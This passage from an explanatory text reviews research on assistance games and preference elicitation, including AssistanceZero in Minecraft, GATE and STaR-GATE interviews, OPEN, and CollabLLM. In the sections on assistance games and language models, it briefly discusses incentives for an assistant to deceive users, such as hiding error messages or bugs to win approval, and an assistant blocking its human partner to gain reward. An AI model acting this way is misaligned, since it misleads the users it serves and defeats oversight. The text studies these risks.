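The researchers blame a noisy reward. The assistant and the human share the reward, so much of what the assistant receives depends on blocks the human placed. Sensible guesses about an unknown house are also often wrong. Suppose 40% of the assistant's blocks are correct early in training and the other 60% land in cells that should be empty. Each block then earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, while standing still earns 0. PPO therefore learns to stop building long before it learns to recognise houses.

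The researchers tried several fixes, such as removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for choosing the right block type. With the best combination, the assistant built 7% of the house. The researchers warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might then earn more reward by preventing the human from placing any.

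The results below come from 1,000 test episodes with a simulated human that imitates real players. "Human actions" is the number of blocks the simulated human placed or broke.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

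### Predicting the house, then planning

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching a tree of possible continuations, which requires the position each move leads to and that position's value. The Minecraft assistant has neither, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the human's hidden plan.

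AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. A neural network with a memory reads everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- for every cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house, which serves as the assistant's belief;
- a probability for each action the human might take next, which serves as its user model.

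The search then repeats the following steps.

1. Choose the assistant action that has done best in the search so far, with a bonus for actions that the network favours but the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the resulting state and run the network again on the longer history, which updates the belief.
4. Estimate the reward for this step by averaging over the houses that the network considers possible.
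5. Continue until the search reaches a situation it has not seen before. Take the network's estimate of future reward there, and use the total to update the scores of all the actions that led to it.

Suppose the network gives a cell a 70% chance of being wood and a 30% chance of being air. Placing wood is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance of wood is only 45%, placing it is worth −0.1, and the assistant is better off working elsewhere until its partner's next moves change the odds. Because step 3 updates the belief inside the search, the assistant can also plan for what it may learn, as the formula for the best POMDP policy requires.

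During training, the simulator has access to the plan, so after each batch of play it can give the network the correct block type for every cell. This is far more informative than a single noisy reward. The network also learns to predict what the human did, how much reward followed, and which actions the search favored.

Training PPO to predict the house didn't improve the best version of PPO, so better predictions alone don't seem to be enough. AssistanceZero also uses its predictions to plan. Without memory, the assistant's net contribution fell to about zero. The search mattered mainly during training, since the trained network did just as well when it chose actions directly.

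### Finding a realistic partner for training

All of this requires a simulated human to train with. One option is to train two networks together from scratch, where only one is given the goal. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) did this in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, using a game about collecting fruit on a small grid. One network, the "principal", was told whether to collect lemons or plums, and the other, the assistant, had to infer which.

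In a related game, where each player could see only neighbouring cells, the pair developed a way for the assistant to ask questions. To ask about an object, the assistant moved into the principal's view, and the principal stepped towards the object only if they should collect it.

These habits only partly carried over to games with people. Ten participants scored 3.8 on average when collecting fruit alone and 4.2 with a trained assistant. The assistant and the partner it had trained with scored 4.6. In 12% of games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games, pairs of a person and an assistant did as well as the trained pairs. Woodward and colleagues attribute the gap to co-adaptation, because the two networks had learned to interpret each other's habits, which human players didn't share.

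Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained the human model first and kept it fixed while the assistant learned. They recorded five people building 18 houses, half of them alone and half with an experienced player who couldn't see the plan. They then compared eight models of three kinds:

- Two models learned to build as efficiently as possible, without any human data.
- Three models used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded actions.
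- Three models used a method called piKL, which plans ahead but favours actions that the imitation model considers likely.

The table shows four of the eight. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the moves of people building alone, and lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
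| Efficient builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

The efficient builders were much too fast and predicted real players badly. The imitation model predicted individual moves best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning brought its speed close to that of real players and made its predictions only slightly less accurate.

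The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the efficient builders produced the worst. This is a practical problem for theories that treat people as approximately rational, because the models based on that assumption were poor training partners.

The piKL partner plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so its planning gives it no reason to place a block just to teach the assistant. The assistant can still learn from the partner's actions, since people usually break a block because it doesn't belong there.

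### Tests with other assistants and real players

The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on common ways of training language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes and acted only when it was confident, much as the coding tool GitHub Copilot completes a line of code. The second started from that model and was trained to imitate the experienced human assistant through supervised fine-tuning. The simulated partner, now a piKL model, needed 245 actions when building alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero.

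The researchers did not compare their approach with RLHF. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and they doubted that anyone could judge whether a step to the left was better than a step up. That is a fair reason, but without the comparison we don't know whether an assistance game would beat RLHF on the same task.

In the study with real players, sixteen people each built one house five times, starting with a practice round. They then built it alone, with the supervised assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in an order that varied between participants. The participants, but not their assistants, could see the plan as translucent blocks. The researchers told participants nothing about the assistant they were playing with.

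Participants rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the supervised assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They had to place or break significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone, and they were impressed by its ability to learn from corrections.

The estimates are rough, with 16 participants, but the difference between the two AI assistants is large. The human expert's higher rating suggests that an assistant could learn more about the plan by watching more carefully. The count of human actions includes undoing the assistant's mistakes, so the reduction in human actions already accounts for that work, though not for the attention needed to notice the mistakes.

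The assistant could work without asking questions because its partner was building the same house at the same time, so it could infer the plan from the partner's actions. If someone asks an assistant to clean up a disk and then leaves the room, the assistant has no further actions to learn from.

### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in tests, but there is no proof that its policy is close to the best one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a simpler game in which such proofs are possible. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees a current preference $\theta_t$ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant can observe.

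Even this game has a huge number of strategies. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. The researchers measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the rewards received, $r_t$, with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_R;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

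The algorithms achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 63%, with regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the best pair would earn 0.8 per round, the players are guaranteed to average at least about 0.51 in the long run. Halving the bound on their average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the bound takes only about four times as many.

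Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee better than 63% in every game of this kind unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. This is a worst-case result, so an assistant could still do much better in a game with more structure, such as building houses.

The guarantee also requires the human to follow a learning algorithm. The human works out a good joint plan, follows their own half of it and rarely changes it, while the assistant keeps adapting. Few people would behave like this. The preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. A shopper who changes their mind after seeing the assistant's suggestions would violate this condition. The researchers prove that learning faces fundamental limits without it.

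### Does the assistant still have a reason to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception that exist in RLHF, such as the incentive to hide error messages. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the human actually wants, so the assistant gains no reward by deceiving them.

In the Minecraft training, a program scores the assistant by comparing the blocks with the plan, so an assistant that made its partner believe a wall was finished would get no points for the missing blocks. However, the experiments provide little evidence about deception, because both players can see almost everything on the grid.

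When the assistant works with a real user, no program has access to $\theta$. The assistant relies on what it learned from simulated people whose goals were known, so the claim depends on how closely the user model resembles real users. If the simulated partners always break misplaced blocks, the assistant will learn that a block its partner leaves alone is probably correct. When a real player overlooks a misplaced block behind a wall, the assistant then becomes more confident that the block is correct. The assistant has no incentive to mislead anyone, but the mistake survives because nobody noticed it, as it might under RLHF.

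People often give AI systems no explicit feedback in real conversations. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, used a language model to label about 239,000 follow-up messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. The model classified 14% as criticism, about 1% as praise and the rest as neutral. Some neutral messages may come from dissatisfied users, because a user who notices a poor answer may simply rephrase the request.

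If developers want the assistant to keep learning after release, the reward must come from users, whom the assistant might fool. Emmons and colleagues point out that RLHF can be seen as a way to solve an assistance game in which the human's only action is to choose between two attempts. So an assistant trained in an assistance game might still learn to fool users. Computing the reward from a known goal protects against this, but even then an assistant may have other reasons to withhold information, as the examples of hidden software versions showed.

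### Attempts with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing to train language models in the same way. The actions would be messages instead of block placements, and the hidden goals would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. A simulated user would see a description, but the assistant would see only the conversation. Another language model would then use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

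They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, especially when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages. It should also reduce the incentive for deception, because the judge has access to the goal even if the assistant fools the simulated user. But a language-model judge can also make mistakes. Their alternative for programming tasks seems safer. The goal is a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user, so the assistant gains by fixing bugs that the user would never notice.

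Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar design in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The simulated user and the judges had access to the user's goal, but the assistant did not, and the reward came at the end of a conversation of up to five exchanges. They trained several copies of a small assistant and varied only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had written to ChatGPT.

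In one study, 283 people compared replies from two assistants during writing tasks. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original, untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original 58% of the time. The assistant trained with the role-playing user had scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user during training, but its score fell to 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. As in Minecraft, a training partner based on human data produced a more useful assistant. The study measured only which replies people preferred, so it can't show whether the training reduced deception.

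Naous and colleagues removed the separate judge. Their simulated user privately rates each reply from 1 to 5, and those ratings train the assistant. The method gives credit for each turn, and it matched the results of using outside judges with less than half the computation. But the ratings cover only faults a user could notice, so the reward is again a user's approval, and an assistant that hid a bug well enough could still get a 5.

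Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, argue against assuming that a user's goal is fixed and comes from a known set. A shopper may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and say that it can't contain dairy only after being asked a question. Their method, GOOD, needs no additional training. During the conversation, a language model proposes possible sets of goals in plain words, removes unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs. The agent acts on the most likely set and can ask about any goals that remain uncertain. In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, GOOD matched users' wishes better than agents that didn't track goals explicitly. Ma and colleagues don't claim that its decisions are optimal.

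An assistant may also be able to help without working out the goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained one to increase a person's "empowerment", their ability to bring about the changes they want, and to leave important decisions to that person. The training used only existing text, with no human ratings. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them, so they spent less attention on unwanted suggestions.

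## Models that interview people about their preferences: GATE and STaR-GATE

The Minecraft assistant could learn about its partner's plan only by watching, but a language model can also ask questions. By 2023, GPT-4 could hold an interview without special training. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more about a person from such an interview than from the person's own written description. They called the method generative active task elicitation (GATE).

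### Five minutes with GPT-4

Each participant spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences in one of three domains. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgements from what they had written.

| Domain | What GPT-4 had to learn | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Which online articles the person would want to read | 16 |
| Morality | When, if ever, the person thinks it ethical to steal a loaf of bread | 28 |
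| Email addresses | Which strings the person considers well-formed addresses | 54 |

The researchers split 388 participants into groups of about 20 to 30, one for each combination of domain and method. In three of the methods, GPT-4 ran the conversation, either making up examples for the person to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended questions. In a fourth, people wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In the articles domain, two more groups labelled real news articles, which a program picked either at random or from 15 clusters to cover a range of topics.

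GPT-4 gave each prediction as a probability. When it gave an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The researchers measured, minute by minute, how far this score rose above GPT-4's score with no information, so a method that learned faster did better.

In the final version, published under the same title, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report that open-ended questions beat written descriptions for both articles and email addresses, and also beat labelled examples for articles. In the bread domain, interviews improved on GPT-4's unaided guesses but did no better than written descriptions. When the researchers compared only the scores at the end of the five minutes, interviews still generally led, but fewer differences were statistically significant. They conclude that the model learns quickly at first and then levels off,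 so continuing the interview may not be worth the person's time.

Participants also rated mental effort from 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

### What a label leaves out

Someone may like an article about tennis because they follow the tournaments or because they want a better serve. A label recording that they liked the article doesn't show which, and a few more labels may not either, but the person can give the reason right away if they can answer in words.

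Reasons also apply to cases that nobody has asked about. One participant told GPT-4 that stealing bread for a starving child was ethical because it helped a child. The same person said stealing was wrong for someone who could afford bread but found the store closed, because it would damage the store. Knowing these reasons, and not just the yes and the no, helps predict what this person would think of smashing a window to get a loaf.

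People find it hard to describe their preferences fully unprompted. Those who wrote descriptions of their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the new cases. For the bread question, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. For email addresses, the written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. Interviews could raise such cases in advance, and participants said the interviews brought up more new considerations about bread and email addresses than about articles.

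### Whether a question can create its answer

Raising a new consideration can also influence someone. A person who has never thought about who owns the bread may start to care about it because GPT-4 asked whether stealing from a large corporation was different, and the model would then record a preference it had helped to create.

Li and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing how people judged the new cases after an interview and after writing a description. About the same proportion of each group said yes to each case. This result is reassuring, but the comparison used averages across small groups, so it would miss a question that pushed some people toward yes and others toward no. The people who wrote descriptions had also just spent several minutes thinking about the subject.

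The wording of a question can change a person's answer without changing what they want. For an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the researchers drafted questions to steer how people compare two paths. The candidates included "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" A sensible person could choose a different path for each question, because a good decision can have a bad immediate outcome. A system that records both answers as "prefers this path" will misrepresent at least one of them.

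An interviewer can also get stuck on a topic. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the study with Mixtral, an open model, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience, perhaps in a post-apocalyptic scenario. The transcript gave a lopsided picture of the participant's tastes.

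So these studies provide stronger evidence that questions distort what the model records than that they change what people want. None of the studies included a follow-up weeks later to see whether participants' preferences had lasted.

### STaR-GATE: training the interviewer

GATE relies on a prompt that tells the model to ask informative questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a small model, Mistral 7B, to ask better ones. A larger model, Mixtral, plays a user whose profile is hidden from Mistral 7B. One profile describes Zara, an astrophysicist in the Andes who loves sailing. The user asks an everyday question, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and Mistral 7B has to find out what matters to them.

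The training works as follows.

1. Write an ideal answer. GPT-4 sees both the profile and the request and writes a personalised answer. The researchers did this for 25,500 pairs of profiles and requests, 500 of them for testing.
2. Sample conversations. For each training pair, the questioner holds ten conversations with the simulated user, with up to three questions in each.
3. Select the best one. Let $t$ be the request, $g$ the ideal answer and $s$ a conversation. The program keeps the conversation that makes the ideal answer most probable according to the original, untrained questioner:

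$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; \log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

4. Write a reply. The current questioner answers the request using the selected conversation.
5. Fine-tune. The original model trains on the selected questions and the reply, but not on the simulated user's words.
6. Repeat with the new questioner and a different set of requests and profiles.

Step 3 works because useful information makes many words of the ideal answer slightly easier to predict, and these small gains multiply. If a conversation made every word 10% more probable, a 100-word answer would become nearly 14,000 times more probable ($1.1^{100}$). Asking about Zara's work could have this effect, but asking about her favourite colour probably wouldn't.

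To test the trained model, the researchers gave GPT-4 the profile and had it choose between replies from the trained and original models. GPT-4 chose the trained model's replies 72% of the time after two rounds of training. The researchers then changed parts of the method to find out where the gain came from.

| Version | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Train on questions and the model's own replies | 72% after two rounds |
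| Train on questions only | Falls with each round |
| Train on questions and GPT-4's ideal answers | Falls at first, then settles at 50% |
| Trained model asks, original model replies | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |

A model trained only on questions forgets how to answer and keeps asking. Training it on the ideal answers as well could fix this, but it could also teach the model to invent details about people, because GPT-4 saw each person's whole profile when it wrote those answers. For example, its advice to Zara compares unexpected interview questions to her mysterious letters, which may not have come up in the conversation. The model's own replies contain fewer invented details because it had seen only the conversation when it wrote them.

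The last row of the table shows that asking better questions helps a model little if it hasn't learned to use the answers. This may be the study's most useful result for anyone building such a system.

The win rate fell to 65% when a smaller Mistral model played the user, and peaked at 62% with Google's Gemma. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that these models may be worse at playing the user. The questioner may also have adapted to the model it trained with, as the fruit-collecting networks did.

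No real people took part in STaR-GATE, and GPT-4 both wrote the ideal answers and judged the replies. Li and colleagues had found that simulated people were a good guide to which interview methods worked for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. STaR-GATE also fixed the length of each conversation and didn't penalise the model for asking questions, so training taught it what to ask, but not whether a question was worth the user's time.

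Another weakness is that step 3 selects whole conversations, so the model also trains on pointless questions in good conversations. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model on individual questions instead. They start with a user profile, generate questions that it answers, and remove those answers one step at a time. The model then learns to reverse the process by asking for the missing information, moving from broad questions to specific ones.

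### Keeping explicit weights

In both GATE and STaR-GATE, the model's belief about the person is only implicit in how it reads the transcript. OPEN, the system in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), keeps that belief as numbers outside the language model. OPEN also recommends news articles.

First, GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. Each feature has a weight, which is uncertain at the start. The system adds up the weights of an article's features to estimate its appeal, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which of two articles the reader would choose. It then searches for the comparison whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights (the one with the highest expected information gain). GPT-4 puts that comparison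 into ordinary language, with made-up articles as examples, and the system updates the weights based on the reader's choice.

Weights contain information that a ranking doesn't. Suppose two readers both rank science first, politics second and travel third, but one reader's weights are 3, 2 and 1.5 and the other's are 5, 2 and 1.5. An article about the politics of travel scores 3.5 for both. The first reader would prefer it to a science article, which scores 3, but the second would prefer the science article, which scores 5. People can usually say what they like most, but few could state such numbers. Handa and colleagues found that participants' own rankings were a poor guide to their choices.

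About 40 people tested each version of the system, answering questions for five minutes and then choosing between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN learned people's preferences faster than GPT-4 alone. Even when both used the answers to the same questions, the explicit weights gave better predictions than GPT-4. Participants found all the versions about equally demanding, though some complained about GPT-4's open-ended interviews. One said the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another said it kept repeating the same question.

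OPEN's main limitation is that it can't discover a preference outside its list of features, such as one for short articles. The baking robot had the same limitation, since its possible goals covered only fillings. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang et al. (2025) rely more on the language model. They fine-tune it to estimate its own uncertainty, then choose questions by simulating the possible answers. They demonstrate this approach on opinion polls and student assessment.

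### Questions that are easy to answer

A question that is informative in theory can be useless in practice if people can't answer it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. A popular method at the time chose questions that would rule out as many possibilities as it could, so it would split the range in half and ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, speeds that nobody can tell apart. The paper also proves that, by this method's own standard, a choice between two identical movements is an ideal question.

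The trouble is that the robot may be unable to predict an answer for two different reasons. It may not know the person's taste, or the person may have no clear preference between the options. Only the first kind of uncertainty makes a question worth asking. Information gain separates the two:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,[\,H(\text{answer} \mid \theta)\,]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the tastes they might have.

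Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to prefer slow or fast movement. If it offers 2 or 8 metres per second, people of either kind pick the speed that suits them 99% of the time. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the person's is 0.08 bits, so the question gains 0.92 bits. If it offers 4.9 or 5.1, they pick the more suitable speed only 52% of the time, and the gain is about 0.001 bits. The robot could ask hundreds of questions like the second and learn less than from the first. The active-learning rules that favour near-ties between two replies run a similar risk if the annotator can't see a difference either.

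Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's gain, based for example on the time it takes to answer. The robot stops asking when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question.

They tried the method with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and with 12 people on a real robot. In every task, participants found its questions easier than those of the older method. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to these questions. The easier questions therefore helped the robot as well as the user, because people gave fewer meaningless answers.

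Developers of language models now write the same advice into prompts. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) prompts a baseline system to ask one question at a time and offer choices such as "brief/moderate/detailed". Ready-made choices take less effort to answer than an open-ended question, but they limit the answer to what the interviewer has already thought of and leave no room for a consideration that neither side had listed.

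### Later studies with real participants

Recent work supports the early finding that interviews help predict people's tastes. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), a language model interviewed 30 people about what they find attractive in images, and a prediction system then estimated their ratings. Without the interview data, the system did no better than an ordinary deep-learning predictor.

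The results for moral choices are much less encouraging. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, used a language model to interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy when given the full transcript and 39.2% when given no information about them. Guessing the most common answer was 40.7% accurate.

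The interviews did provide some information about people. With them, the model could identify the Myers–Briggs personality type of 54% of people within two guesses, up from 33%. But when the researchers used another model to examine the wrong predictions, it classified 85% of them as cases where the transcript contained nothing to distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives.

GATE's interviews did improve predictions about stealing bread, and the most likely reason for the difference is that those interviews were about stealing bread. The interviewer in the later study asked about people's lives in general. Like the household robot that asks where its owner would hide from aliens, it didn't know which decisions it would have to predict. Five minutes of questions about a specific decision may improve predictions of it more than an hour of questions about someone's character.

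Su and colleagues also tested whether follow-up questions work better when they depend on earlier answers. Among 26 people, adaptive follow-ups gave 40.2% accuracy and a fixed set gave 39.4%, a difference easily explained by chance. Neither set beat the simple baselines, so this result is weak evidence about topics where interviews do work. But they cite a larger preregistered study of marketing ratings in which adaptive interviews also did no better than fixed questionnaires. The original GATE study had no group that answered a fixed list of questions, so some of GATE's advantage may have come from asking questions at all, rather than from adapting them.

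Models also have trouble deciding for themselves how long to keep asking, a problem GATE hid because a timer ended its interviews. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave models vague requests from a simulated user, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from someone who wanted a toy excavator. The model could ask questions before settling on one of 15 possible tasks. Across 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, average accuracy ranged from 22% for shopping to 32% for command-line tasks, while people in the same setting reached 48%. GPT-5.4 typically stopped asking after one or two turns. Extra training improved a small Qwen model, but it still did worse than people.

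*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after the questions. In the study, 180 people were given everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Everyone then received three replies, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions. For the lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the related question was whether the person wanted to install it themselves. A faulty reply could fit that choice and still miss the deadline.

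The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the replies, asked for fewer changes, and accepted more replies unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision they had been asked about than in the rest of it. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the problem.

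The replies that followed questions were also better tailored, so the experiment can't show whether people checked less carefully because they had been asked questions or because the replies suited them. In ordinary use, questions and better-tailored replies come together anyway. An assistant that asks about one detail of a request should probably check its answer against the user's other requirements before showing it, because the user is then less likely to check them.

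## CollabLLM: rewarding a reply by how the conversation goes on

STaR-GATE taught a model what to ask but not when to ask. CollabLLM, a training method from researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, treats a question as one of many possible replies. It rewards each reply according to how the conversation turns out when a simulated user continues it. The paper, by Wu and colleagues, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

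### How a small bias in ratings grows

Wu and colleagues give an example of how rating single replies favours a confident guess over a question. A user asks for a Python function that tokenizes a text file, which roughly means splitting it into words. One reply is a full program that also changes everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asks about details such as which tokenizer to use. A language model rates the program as more helpful because it looks more complete. Scoring only the code gives both replies zero, since the program is wrong and the question contains no code.

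Training then magnifies the bias. If raters choose the guess over the question in 70% of comparisons, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the starting odds of guessing by $e^{0.85/\beta}$, which is about 30 when $\beta$ is 0.25. If training reached that optimum, a model that began by asking half the time would end up asking about 3% of the time, even though raters preferred the question in 30% of comparisons.

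### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang and colleagues used simulated users to label each candidate question by the answers it led to. To find out how much this rule matters, they also labelled the same questions by other rules and trained a model on each set of labels. The table gives F1 scores for models that always asked one question before answering.

| How the better question was chosen | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
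|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| By a reward model trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| By how probable the right answers became, much as in STaR-GATE | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| By whether the final answers were right | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The reward model was trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies, yet it barely helped two of the three models and slightly harmed the third. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to solve the problem.

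The method was less successful at teaching models when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3. Asking at random just as often would have scored 23.4.

Asking questions also raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 on queries with only one valid answer, so it did more than resolve ambiguity. One possible reason is that the simulated user had access to the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still include hints.

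### Scoring the rest of the conversation

Zhang and colleagues' method covers one question followed by one answer, but writing an article or a program usually takes longer. CollabLLM extends the idea to any reply at any point in a conversation. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $m$ a possible reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation. The reply's *multiturn-aware reward* is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h,\, m)}\,[\,R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\,].$$

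This is the average score of the conversations that could follow the reply. The score $R^*$ has three parts:

$$R^* = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{engagement}.$$

Wu and colleagues measure task success by extracting the final document, program or answer from the conversation and comparing it with a reference solution. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the user has to read or write, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. A language-model judge scores engagement from 0 to 1.

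GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It is given the goal and instructed to make vague requests at first, keep its effort low and occasionally make mistakes, such as misspelling a word.

Simulating every conversation to the end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues simulate only the next two exchanges, with three continuations per reply. Rewarding a single reply can therefore take six more messages from the simulated user, six more replies from the model, and the scoring of three conversations, whereas an ordinary reward model processes the reply once. Looking further ahead generally gave better results but took more computation, and Wu and colleagues chose two exchanges as a compromise. The simulations happen only in training, so the trained model replies without this extra computation.

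### A guess against a question

Suppose a guess would be right for 40% of users, while asking a question takes one exchange and raises the chance of success to 90%. Success adds 1 to the reward, and the exchange subtracts 0.1, which is the penalty for 200 tokens at the rate Wu and colleagues set for programming and mathematics (0.0005 per token). For simplicity, this example leaves out the engagement score and the length of the final answer.

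| What the score covers | Guess | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The next reply only | 0.4 | 0 at best |
| The whole conversation, if users give up after a wrong guess | 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| The whole conversation, if users correct a wrong guess | 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.9 − $c$) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

Guessing scores higher when only the next reply counts, but asking scores much higher if a wrong guess ends the conversation. In the last row, $c$ is the penalty for having to read and correct a wrong draft, and a correction works as well as an answer to the question. The guess is worth 0.88 if $c$ is also 0.1, so the model should guess, but it is worth only 0.76 if $c$ is 0.3, so the model should ask.

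The two are equal when $c$ is about 0.23, or 470 tokens. So a question is most useful when the model would otherwise write something long, and the reward reflects this only if it penalizes length.

### Training and tests

Wu and colleagues used the reward to train a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in several ways. To create training conversations, they had GPT-4o write several replies at each turn, kept the one with the highest reward, and let the simulated user respond to it. Supervised fine-tuning taught the small model to imitate the kept replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of replies to make the higher-reward reply more probable relative to the other. In two online versions, using PPO and DPO, the small model wrote new replies during training and learned from their rewards. Each task had only 500 training problems, and nobody had to label the conversations.

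Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on three tasks, comparing it with the original model and with a copy of that model prompted to ask questions. In the writing task, the simulated user wants something close to an existing article, and the BLEU score measures how much wording the result shares with that article. In the programming task, the final code has to pass tests. The third task uses 200 hard mathematics problems.

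| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing: tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Programming: passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
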